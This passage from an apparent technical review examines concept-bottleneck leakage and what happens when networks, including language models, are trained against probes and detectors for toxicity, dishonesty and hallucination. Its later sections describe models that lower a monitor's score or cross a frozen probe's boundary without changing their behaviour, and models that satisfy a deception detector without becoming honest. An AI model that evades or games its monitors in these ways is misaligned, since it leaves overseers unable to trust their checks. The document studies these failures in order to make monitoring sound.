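A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* compares training on a detector with using it only for audits. Suppose ordinary training produces a good model with probability 0.6, a bad model that the detector would catch with probability 0.3, and a bad model that it would miss with probability 0.1. If developers discard every model that fails the audit and start again, the model they release is bad with probability 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. If they train on the detector instead, some of the models it would have caught become good and others become bad models that it misses. Training on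 the detector is better only if fewer than about 14% of the models it would have caught become ones it misses, since 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.14 is about 0.14.

The essay's author objected that a single model can behave well on some occasions and badly on others, so the chance of getting a wholly good or bad model is the wrong thing to calculate. The example also assumes that developers have the resources to start again. Still, the example shows why a detector that works well in an audit might be a poor training target. It also shows why, even when the detector is used only for audits, undetectable failures make up a larger share of the models that pass than of all the models audited.

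Other proposals try to preserve a trustworthy check on the model. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* would allow training on internals only as a last step. It rules out training for capability during or after that step, because this could teach the model to misbehave more subtly. Developers would run their safety evaluations on the model as it was before the last step, and trust the final model no more than the earlier one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours being more open to training on such signals, though it accepts that this will partly teach models to hide misbehaviour.

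## Does a network that predicts a concept also use it?

A network that predicts its concepts accurately may not use them as intended, even in a strict concept bottleneck, where the answer head receives only concept values. Those values can carry more information than their names describe, which is called leakage, and the answer head can use that extra information. Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters, partly because networks that leak are often more accurate than those that don't.

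### How a decimal can carry the answer

Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs, and its only concept is "has fur". Every animal in the data has fur, so a head that received the true value could only guess. The encoder outputs 0.9 for cats and 0.7 for dogs. Both count as "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. A head that answers "cat" when the value is above 0.8 gets every animal right.

Joint training favours this solution because its total loss is lower. With λ = 1, its concept loss averages 0.231 and its task loss is 0.007, for a total of 0.238. An encoder that outputs 0.99 for every animal has a concept loss of only 0.010, but its task loss is at least 0.693, so its total is at least 0.703. Raising λ may not help, because the encoder can move its two outputs closer together, to 0.99 and 0.98, and the head can multiply the smaller difference by a larger weight.

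If a person corrects "has fur" to its true value of 1, the head's score becomes 10 for every animal. The head then classifies every dog as a cat, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where c stands for the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ for the predicted probabilities, and H for the remaining uncertainty about the answer y. In the example, knowing that an animal has fur leaves one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the decimal leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. With many concepts, researchers can only estimate these quantities.

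### Leakage in trained networks

Leakage can occur even when the encoder never trains on the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained an encoder to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a dataset that contained neither. Every concept label was therefore "no". They froze the encoder and trained a second network to judge from its two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

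The probabilities depend on how far an image lies from the encoder's decision boundary, so they vary even among digits that are clearly not 4s. In this case they followed the main direction in which the images differed, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. A jointly trained bottleneck had concept units for only the first two numbers. When the signs of those two differ, the answer depends on the third, so a network given only the first two signs can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two units also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC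 of about 0.75. Adding an extra unit with no assigned concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit did not consistently learn the missing concept.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found the same effect on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used. They trained bottlenecks with just one of the ten concepts and compared them with a head that received that concept's true value.

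| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint bottleneck did almost as well with one concept as with all ten, so its single unit must have carried much more information than the concept it was named after. The other two bottlenecks performed similarly to the true-value head. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only sound variant.

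Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influence an output, to see what each concept prediction was based on. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even with independent training. But saliency maps can be unreliable, and the researchers suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit bottlenecks.

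### Hard concepts and side channels

The most direct remedy is to give the head only yes-or-no values, known as hard concepts. In the fur example, the head would receive 1 for both animals and could only guess. The 2022 paper *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* reports this outcome on artificial data whose concepts held no information about the answer. Accuracy was high when the head received probabilities and near 50% when it received hard values.

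Hard concepts usually make a network less accurate. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Marton Havasi and colleagues (2022), gives two reasons. The concept list may be incomplete, and an encoder that predicts each concept separately can't represent the fact that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. For the second problem, they made the encoder autoregressive, so that it predicts each concept from the image and the concepts it has already predicted. These are their results on the bird photographs:

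| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard concepts, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the network almost never got every concept right but still identified 82.1% of the birds. The autoregressive model nearly matched the best species accuracy without leaking information through decimals. But the comparison between hard values and probabilities isn't entirely fair, because the hard models had a two-layer head and the others a linear one. The first and fourth models trained their encoders on the same objective, so the 20-point gap in their concept accuracy probably comes from other settings, such as the number of training epochs (60 versus 150).

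Modelling how concepts relate to each other also makes corrections more effective. Park reports 96.9% species accuracy after five corrections with a hard-concept model that updates the other concepts after each correction, compared with 76.8% for a hard bottleneck that treats concepts separately.

To handle incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues used a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables. They also defined a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), which is the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts provide. In the three-number task, the answer has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the first two signs removes half of it on average, so the score is about 0.5.

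When the concept list was short, the side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of the leaking model, and corrections still worked. The hard model's head had trained on the true concept values together with the side channel, so corrected inputs resembled its training data.

Hard values don't rule out leakage altogether. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount of information about an image.

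### One concept standing in for another

A network can also predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and the network still confidently predicted concepts such as "black bill". It probably inferred them from the rest of the bird.

In a controlled experiment, researchers trained networks on generated images of six kinds of solid shapes and varied how often rings and icospheres (balls with flat faces) appeared together. They then tested the networks on images in which the shapes appeared independently. Accuracy for rings stayed high, but accuracy for icospheres fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations with less training data. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for rings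 and 43.1% for icospheres, so the network had learned to predict an icosphere when a ring was present. With spheres and icospheres, which look alike, accuracy was about 72% for each.

This failure produces no leakage on the training data by Ragkousis and Parbhoo's measure. The predicted values can be exactly right and contain no information beyond the labels, so rounding them to 0 or 1 would not help. A head may rely on the unit named "icosphere" while its decision depends on rings, just as a unit named "cow-shaped" can track the background.

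Heidemann and colleagues suggest comparing concept accuracy on images that contain both or neither of two concepts with accuracy on images that contain only one. On the bird photographs, accuracy for strongly correlated pairs was lower when only one of the concepts was present. Training a separate network for each concept and giving more weight to images with only one of the two produced promising early results. Both the test and the remedy require such images.

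### The case for benign leakage

Most work on concept models treats leakage as a defect. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega warn in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that concept embedding models may be even less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck models, because their richer vectors tend to leak more.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that a network with an incomplete concept list can't be accurate without some leakage, and that the right kind is harmless. Suppose the representation of each concept i consists of a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign under two conditions:

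sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

Here X is the input, Y the answer, C the true concepts, Ĉ their representations and R all the residuals. The subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the residuals to hold everything the input reveals about the answer beyond what the named concepts reveal. Localisation requires the part that a correction changes to be as informative about the answer as the true concept is.

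To promote sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an endpoint loss, the task loss after every concept has its true value. For cross-entropy, the lowest value this loss can reach with a given representation is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training can't change H(Y | C), so it can lower the loss only by raising the information in the residuals. There is no similar argument for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga still expects localisation because training tends to find simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where corrections put it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

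The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 extra, unnamed units and the endpoint loss identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections improved the hybrid model's answers but did not help a similar model trained without the endpoint loss.

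The two heads also gave their largest weights to similar concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights in the hybrid with the five in the independent bottleneck, and an average of 4.3 matched. The figure was 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points, and 2.0 for a hybrid without the endpoint loss.

In another test, 22 units of an ordinary network received true concept values during training, but no loss term trained the network to predict the concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units came to encode the concepts with an average AUC of 81%. Training a network to use a concept can therefore also teach it to predict that concept.

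These results are good evidence that leakage and effective corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence that the named concepts explain the hybrid's answers. Its extra 26 points of accuracy must come mostly from information outside the 22 concepts, and someone reading the concept values would not see that information. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck with the same concepts gives an equally partial explanation and worse answers.

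The argument also does not cover shortcuts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classes leakage as a form of shortcut learning, while Espinosa Zarlenga considers shortcuts a legitimate concern but a general problem of neural networks. The sufficiency condition is also a problem for designers who want to exclude an unwanted concept. If grass helps predict "cow" in the training data beyond what the named concepts reveal, a sufficient residual has to keep that information about grass.

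### When a correct value makes the answer worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, show that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the paper's authors. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average task loss after the concepts in S receive their true values, and R_∅ is the average loss before any correction. The residual stays fixed. A positive η(S) means that the corrections made the answers worse on average. Endpoint harm is the harm after correcting every concept on the list, and partial harm is the harm after correcting only some of them. A user with hundreds of concepts to check will usually correct only a few.

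They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision. The proof uses a network whose residual can be interpreted only in combination with the encoder's mistakes.

Let C be a named concept and U an unnamed one, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the true answer be Y = C + 10U. The encoder's prediction Ĉ is wrong with probability 0.01. Its residual does not store U directly but records whether U differs from the prediction:

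Z = Ĉ ⊕ U,

where ⊕ gives 0 if two values are equal and 1 if they differ. The head recovers U by comparing the two again, and outputs Ĉ + 10(Ĉ ⊕ Z).

Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, so the true answer is 1, but the encoder wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0. Then Z = 0 and the head outputs 0, an error of 1. If a person corrects the concept to 1 while Z stays at 0, the head computes U = 1 and outputs 11, an error of 10. The same happens whenever the encoder is wrong, so correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Raising the coefficient above 10 can make this increase arbitrarily large, and lowering the encoder's error rate brings sufficiency closer to exact.

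The proof shows that the conditions are not a guarantee, but training on the endpoint loss would still favour a different network over this one. A network that stored U directly in its residual and output Ĉ + 10Z would have the same error before correction, 0.01, and none afterwards. The problem is harder with several concepts, because the endpoint loss doesn't measure the error when only some of them have been corrected.

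### Penalising each harmful step

Suppose a head computes the score 1 + 4c₁ − 4c₂, and a positive score gives the right answer. Both concepts are present, but the encoder predicts 0 for both. The score is 1 before any correction and 1 after both, so correcting both does no harm. If a person corrects only c₂, the score drops to −3 and the answer becomes wrong. The logistic loss rises from 0.31 to 3.05 with that correction, then returns to 0.31 when c₁ is also corrected.

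To prevent this, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss, the average of

max(0, ℓ(S plus i) − ℓ(S)),

where ℓ(S) is the task loss on an example after correcting the set S, and i is the next concept to correct. Training samples a few such steps for each batch. In the example, correcting c₂ first adds a penalty of about 2.7. Gradients from this loss change the head and the residual but not the predicted concepts, so the network can't lower it by altering its concept predictions.

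As written, the monotonic loss is stricter than the goal of preventing harm on average, because it also penalises the network when a true fact reasonably lowers its confidence in the correct answer. If most birds with hooked beaks belong to one species, learning that a bird has a hooked beak should make the network less confident in the bird's true species when it belongs to another.

Verghese and colleagues first tested the losses on artificial data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen unnamed ones. They could check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 correction orders. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The endpoint loss removed endpoint harm but not partial harm. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%.

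They then built 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts, trained three hybrid models on each, and tested 512 random orders of correcting the concepts. Without the new losses, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, correcting them all lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4% and cut the average largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy was about 78% in all three cases.

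Harm was therefore common but small. An order counted as harmful if the loss rose by more than one hundred-millionth. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the typical probability of the correct species by about half a per cent. The losses are averages, though, and the harm can be larger on individual photographs, which are what a user would be correcting.

Less complete concept lists were associated with more harm. In the artificial data, endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders both rose as the answer depended more on unnamed concepts, but the largest partial harm did not. In the bird data, all three measures rose modestly. Verghese and colleagues measured incompleteness as the share of uncertainty about the species that remained when a simple classifier knew the true concepts. This share ranged from 60% to 86%, so the experiment provides little evidence about lists that are nearly complete.

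Correcting concepts may create combinations of concepts and residuals that did not occur in the head's training. An incomplete list of concepts makes the head depend more on the residual, which does not change when a concept is corrected. Correcting concepts in random order may also misrepresent real use, because people would probably start with the concepts that look most doubtful or important.

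### Checking a particular network

A network can have low intervention harm without using its concepts, since a head that ignored all of them would have zero intervention harm and zero monotonic loss. The bird results are close to this. The concept predictions contained many errors, yet correcting all 50 concepts in the models with the endpoint loss changed the average loss by only 0.0019. Large effects on different images may have cancelled out, but the average gives little evidence that the named concepts mattered much.

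The labels used for corrections also matter. Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiment used Koh and colleagues' bird labels, which are the same for every bird of a species. A correction can therefore give the network information about the species that isn't in the photograph, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Verghese and colleagues used labels for individual images, which may be one reason their corrections helped so little.

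A useful check of a network would start with images in which the concept and the features that usually accompany it occur separately, to see whether the encoder recognises the concept itself. The tester would then set the concept to its true and false values while holding the residual fixed, and compare the changes in the answer with what an expert would expect. These edits should include concepts that the image lacks, since Rountree and colleagues found that over half of a bird bottleneck's effect came from concepts labelled absent. The tester would also swap the residuals of two images with identical concept values. If the answers follow the residuals, the named concepts did not determine them, even if the network predicted those concepts accurately.

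## Does a penalty change the decision or only the measurement?

Network B, which outputs s + 2b, can lower a penalty on its use of the background without changing any of its answers. Suppose the earlier layers store the background as 2b instead of b, and the last step halves its weight on that number from 2 to 1. The output is still s + 2b, but its slope with respect to the stored number drops from 2 to 1, so the squared-gradient penalty drops from 4 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the total loss falls from 0.449 to 0.149. If the background is stored at ten times the original scale, the penalty drops to 0.04, and the network still classifies every animal on grass as a cow.

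Applying batch normalisation to the layer removes this loophole. It rescales the stored background to a variance of one whatever the earlier layers do, so the weight has to return to 2 and the penalty to 4. *Deep Concept Removal*, by Klochkov and colleagues, uses batch normalisation for a similar reason. Freezing the earlier layers, as Dreyer and colleagues do, also works. The cosine penalty from *Concept Distillation* isn't enough by itself, because doubling the scale of b alone changes the gradient from (1, 2) to (1, 1) and lowers its cosine with b from 0.89 to 0.71.

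### Zero gradient at every training point

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a network can reduce that effect to zero at the points where training measures it. Suppose the last step outputs s + 3b − b³. When b is 1 or −1, the background terms equal 2 or −2, so the output matches network B's on every image. The slope of those terms, 3 − 3b², is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero, even in a normalised layer. But replacing grass with sand behind a cow still changes the output from 3 to −1.

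*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this failure in a small trained network. The network had to classify points on a plane by their horizontal position, and the loss penalised the slope of its output in the vertical direction. The resulting decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved overall, so height still affected the answer. A strong penalty on large weights straightened the boundary by making the whole network smoother. This smoothing can reduce accuracy, because a network may need to respond sharply to the intended features.

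Heo and colleagues propose training on larger changes instead. Their loss for an example x is

ℓ(x) + α × max ℓ(x + ε ⊙ m), over all ε with no entry larger than κ in size,

where ℓ is the task loss, m marks the irrelevant features, and α weights the extra term. If κ is 2, the search can turn grass into sand, which raises the logistic loss for the cow from 0.049 to 1.31. If κ is 0.1, the output falls only from 3 to about 2.97, and the loophole stays open.

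Finding the worst change is also difficult when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model in which D irrelevant features each equal the answer, while the one relevant feature has noise of variance 1/K. Training on random perturbations gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). When K = 10, that weight falls from 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features to about 0.01 with 1,000. They got their best results by combining perturbations with a gradient penalty, which cut the error rate by 20 to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

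### Better heat maps without better decisions

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether correcting a network's heat maps also corrects its decisions. It used two chest X-ray tasks built to contain shortcuts. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the training images with the condition came from one of two image collections. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the training images with pneumonia showed the chest from the same view. The test images reversed both correlations.

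The researchers marked the relevant region of each image and compared several ways of training a network to ignore the rest. The pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues and a variant called GradMask both penalise gradients outside the region. ActDiff makes a copy of the image with the pixels outside the region shuffled, and penalises the distance between the network's activations for the two versions. The adversarial method trains a probe to tell the two versions apart and an encoder to prevent the probe from doing so. As a control, the researchers trained one network only on the shuffled copies.

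The table gives the AUC on test images, where random guessing scores 0.5. It also gives the overlap between the marked region and the pixels with the largest gradients, as a share of the total area they cover together.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixel penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
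| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but did not improve the heat maps. GradMask produced the best maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. That was still an improvement on the ordinary network, whose AUC of 0.20 means that it usually ranked the images backwards. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the maps. The control had the highest AUC, but its maps were no better than the ordinary network's.

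Maps and accuracy did improve together on an artificial task in which the network had to count crosses and a box in one corner revealed the answer. That shortcut occupied its own part of the image, separate from the crosses. But the view of an X-ray affects the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can rely on the right region and still use the wrong concept.

The maps may also suggest that a network relies on a shortcut when it doesn't. The control network had no spatial pattern to learn from outside the marked region, yet its maps often highlighted the outside. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the region also respond to similar patterns elsewhere. They caution that their datasets were small and the shifts large. The control's pneumonia AUC also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.16). The corrections can do harm where there is no shortcut.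 When view and disease were uncorrelated, ActDiff lowered the pneumonia AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

### What an adversary misses

Adversarial training lowers a different measurement, the accuracy of a probe trained alongside the encoder. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether low probe accuracy means that the encoder has removed the information. Their encoder learned to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, using labels inferred from location and wording. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time.

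After 50 epochs the adversary's accuracy was 49%, close to chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never processed. Without adversarial training, a probe reached 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information, but much less than you would infer from the adversary's accuracy. The new probe probably did better than the adversary because it learned from fixed activations, while the adversary had to adapt to an encoder that kept changing.

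Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Training against five at once lowered the new probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but the encoder could not learn the sentiment task when trained against ten. Making a single adversary larger didn't help on this task, though it did on some others.

Information that a new probe can recover may still have no effect on decisions. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) repeated the tests for gender and age in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, a reply that Elazar co-wrote. After adversarial training, a probe predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy on new authors from the same collection, but only 48 to 53% on five other datasets. Results for age were similar, except that accuracy on blogs was 55.1%. Even without adversarial training, the probes mostly failed on the other datasets. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had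 learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions on new data. They did not retest race, the attribute that Elazar and Goldberg had recovered from unseen tweets.

### When the probe points the wrong way

A probe can also mislead training by measuring more than the unwanted concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the concept has its own features that predict it perfectly. The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

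In the cow example, suppose most images have (s, b) equal to (1, 1) for a cow on grass or (−1, −1) for another animal on sand. In the few exceptions the background is unusually clear, so a cow on sand is (1, −3) and another animal on grass is (−1, 3). A probe for grass that uses only b classifies every image correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that uses (s + b)/√2 also does so, with a larger margin of √2, so training favors it.

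INLP, the repeated projection of Ravfogel and colleagues, would now delete the direction (1, 1)/√2. This changes the first number in the layer from s to (s − b)/2. Network A, which outputs three times that number and never used the background, now outputs 0 for every cow on grass and 6 for a cow on sand. The projection has made its output depend on the background, which INLP was meant to prevent. The remaining direction still helps predict grass, so another round of INLP would delete it and leave nothing.

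Kumar and colleagues looked for the same damage in trained networks. They trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it, and then applied INLP, which should not have reduced their accuracy. On sentence pairs from MultiNLI, where the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and label were correlated in the data used for INLP. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%.

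Stopping early is not a safe remedy. In a synthetic task, the label depended on whether a sentence contained a number word, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. When the concept and label agreed in 80% of examples, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points when task accuracy began to fall. The original classifier had been much less sensitive to length. These results also weaken the inference in *Amnesic Probing*, because accuracy can drop after removal even if the classifier never used the concept.

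Adversarial training fared little better. Kumar and colleagues scored reliance as

|1 − accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of a clean classifier|,

with both accuracies measured on examples where the shortcut fails. A classifier that gets 60% of them right, where a clean one gets 80%, scores 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI, though not to zero, and made no significant difference on either set of tweets. When it started from a clean MultiNLI classifier, the score went up. The damage is not inevitable, though, since joint subspace estimation passed a similar test.

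### Two ways of using a probe score

Designers can choose how to use a probe's score to update a language model's weights. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of doing this on Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model with no safety training. They had the model respond to toxic comments from online discussions and trained linear probes to predict from one layer's activations whether its response was toxic.

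In their supervised version, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, and the loss was

language-modelling loss + λ × p(h),

where p(h) is the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe computes from the activation h. Gradients pass through the probe and change the activations directly. In the preference version, the model wrote five responses to each comment and then learned to prefer the one with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest. Here the probe only chooses examples, and no gradient passes through it.

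Before training, 22 to 23% of responses were toxic. The last column gives the AUC of new probes that Wehner and Fritz trained on the finished models.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.958 |
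| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.957 |

Retrained probes worked well after every kind of training that used a probe. Toxicity became hardest for probes to detect after training with the text classifier, which did not use the activations. Wehner and Fritz suspect that learning to tell high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones gives the model a use for the features that the probe measures.

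The experiment ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses. The supervised model was also learning to produce toxic text, so its weaker result is weak evidence about the effect of gradients.

The AUC depends only on how a probe ranks responses, so it can stay high even when a monitor with a fixed threshold stops working. Suppose toxic responses score 0.9 and others 0.4 before training, and 0.5 and 0.1 afterwards. The AUC is 1 both times, but a monitor that flags scores above 0.6 would miss every toxic response after training. Wehner and Fritz believe that their supervised training caused a shift of this kind, and that lowering the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

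### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes that stay fixed with probes that continue training as the model changes. Gradients pass through the probes in both cases. If zₖ is the score of probe k for a token, with positive scores indicating the unwanted property, the loss is the average over tokens of

Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ).

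A score of 2 adds 3 to the loss, and a score of −1 or less adds nothing. A second term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original. After each change to the model, the updated probes train for a few more steps on the same labelled texts each time.

In tests on harmful requests, the loss from frozen probes reached zero, but the models still complied, with compliance scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the probes' boundaries without a matching change in behaviour. Updated probes lowered the scores substantially. But the loss penalises a property of bad answers without specifying a good one, and many of the new responses were garbled.

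Honesty training had a clearer result. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against updated probes for dishonesty and tested it on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with sixteen. The answers remained coherent, often correcting a false premise in the prompt, and scores on general benchmarks held up. The gains may be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose each version of the model by its score on the same 100 MASK prompts.

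New linear probes could still distinguish honest from dishonest text with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training. Nanda had expected updated probes to be more effective in training and more damaging to later audits, and these results support only the first expectation. But the main audit used prepared examples of honest and dishonest text, so it does not by itself show that a new probe would detect the lies the trained model still tells.

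### Probe scores as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probe scores as the reward in reinforcement learning to try to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, on questions that call for long factual answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, first labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not, and the researchers trained probes to reproduce the labels. One probe finds claims and another flags the doubtful ones. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and this score is the main part of the reward. The rest comes from Gemma's own ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

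During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. The model in training can raise its reward only by writing different text, because changes to its own activations don't directly affect the reward.

Most of the full system's 58% reduction in hallucinations came from inserting corrections, not from changing what the model writes unaided. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 points to the trained model making fewer false claims, 13 to fixing individual claims, and 35 to the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, this last effect produced a 24.9% reduction even with the untrained model.

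Several controls suggest that the 10-point improvement was real. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer. Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by about a point or less, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The reward probes also selected good corrections as well with the trained model's activations as with the original's, so training had not made the probes useless.

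The main weakness is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers. If Gemini misjudges some kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and the evaluation would count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited many labels by hand to reduce this risk. They also acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes if trained for longer than the 360 steps they used.

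### Gradients, refitting and an easier honest solution

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against a deception detector sometimes satisfied it without becoming honest, although some settings did produce honest models. The other experiments suggest why the outcomes differed, but they vary in too many ways to isolate a cause.

Passing gradients through a frozen probe looks like the riskiest combination, because the model can move its activations across the probe's fixed boundary without changing its answers. Prasad and colleagues avoided this by blocking the gradient. The honesty experiment let gradients pass through the probe but did not keep its boundary fixed.

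Neither choice is a guarantee. A reward can favour text that the probe misjudges, and Elazar and Goldberg's adversary kept training throughout but still missed information about race. But their objective was harder to satisfy, because an adversarial encoder has to make two groups indistinguishable, whereas the honesty loss only pushes the model's own answers to one side of a boundary.

Whether a penalty changes the decision probably also depends on how well the network can do the task in the intended way. Gemma's activations already distinguished true claims from false ones well, with an AUC of 0.94, so the model had information it could use to write more accurately. Goodfire reports that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations. The intended solution was much weaker in the pneumonia task. The view of the X-ray matched the label in 90% of training images,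 while networks trained without that correlation reached an AUC of only 0.76. A network that stopped using the view would have classified its training images much less accurately, so using any trace of the view that escaped the penalty would have improved its performance on them.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the conditions one at a time in the same model, with several runs of each. They could plant a cue that gives away the answer and control how many tasks the model can solve without it. They would then add a detector of cue use to training, as either a loss or a reward, and either freeze it or let it keep learning. They should measure the outcome with something that never enters training, such as how often the answer changes when they remove the cue from the input. They should also fit new probes to the cases in which the trained model still uses the cue,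 since an audit has to catch those. Training would have to continue well past the point where the detector's score looks good. If that score keeps falling while the model's use of the cue stays the same, the penalty is changing only the measurement.

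## How to show that a decision depends on a concept

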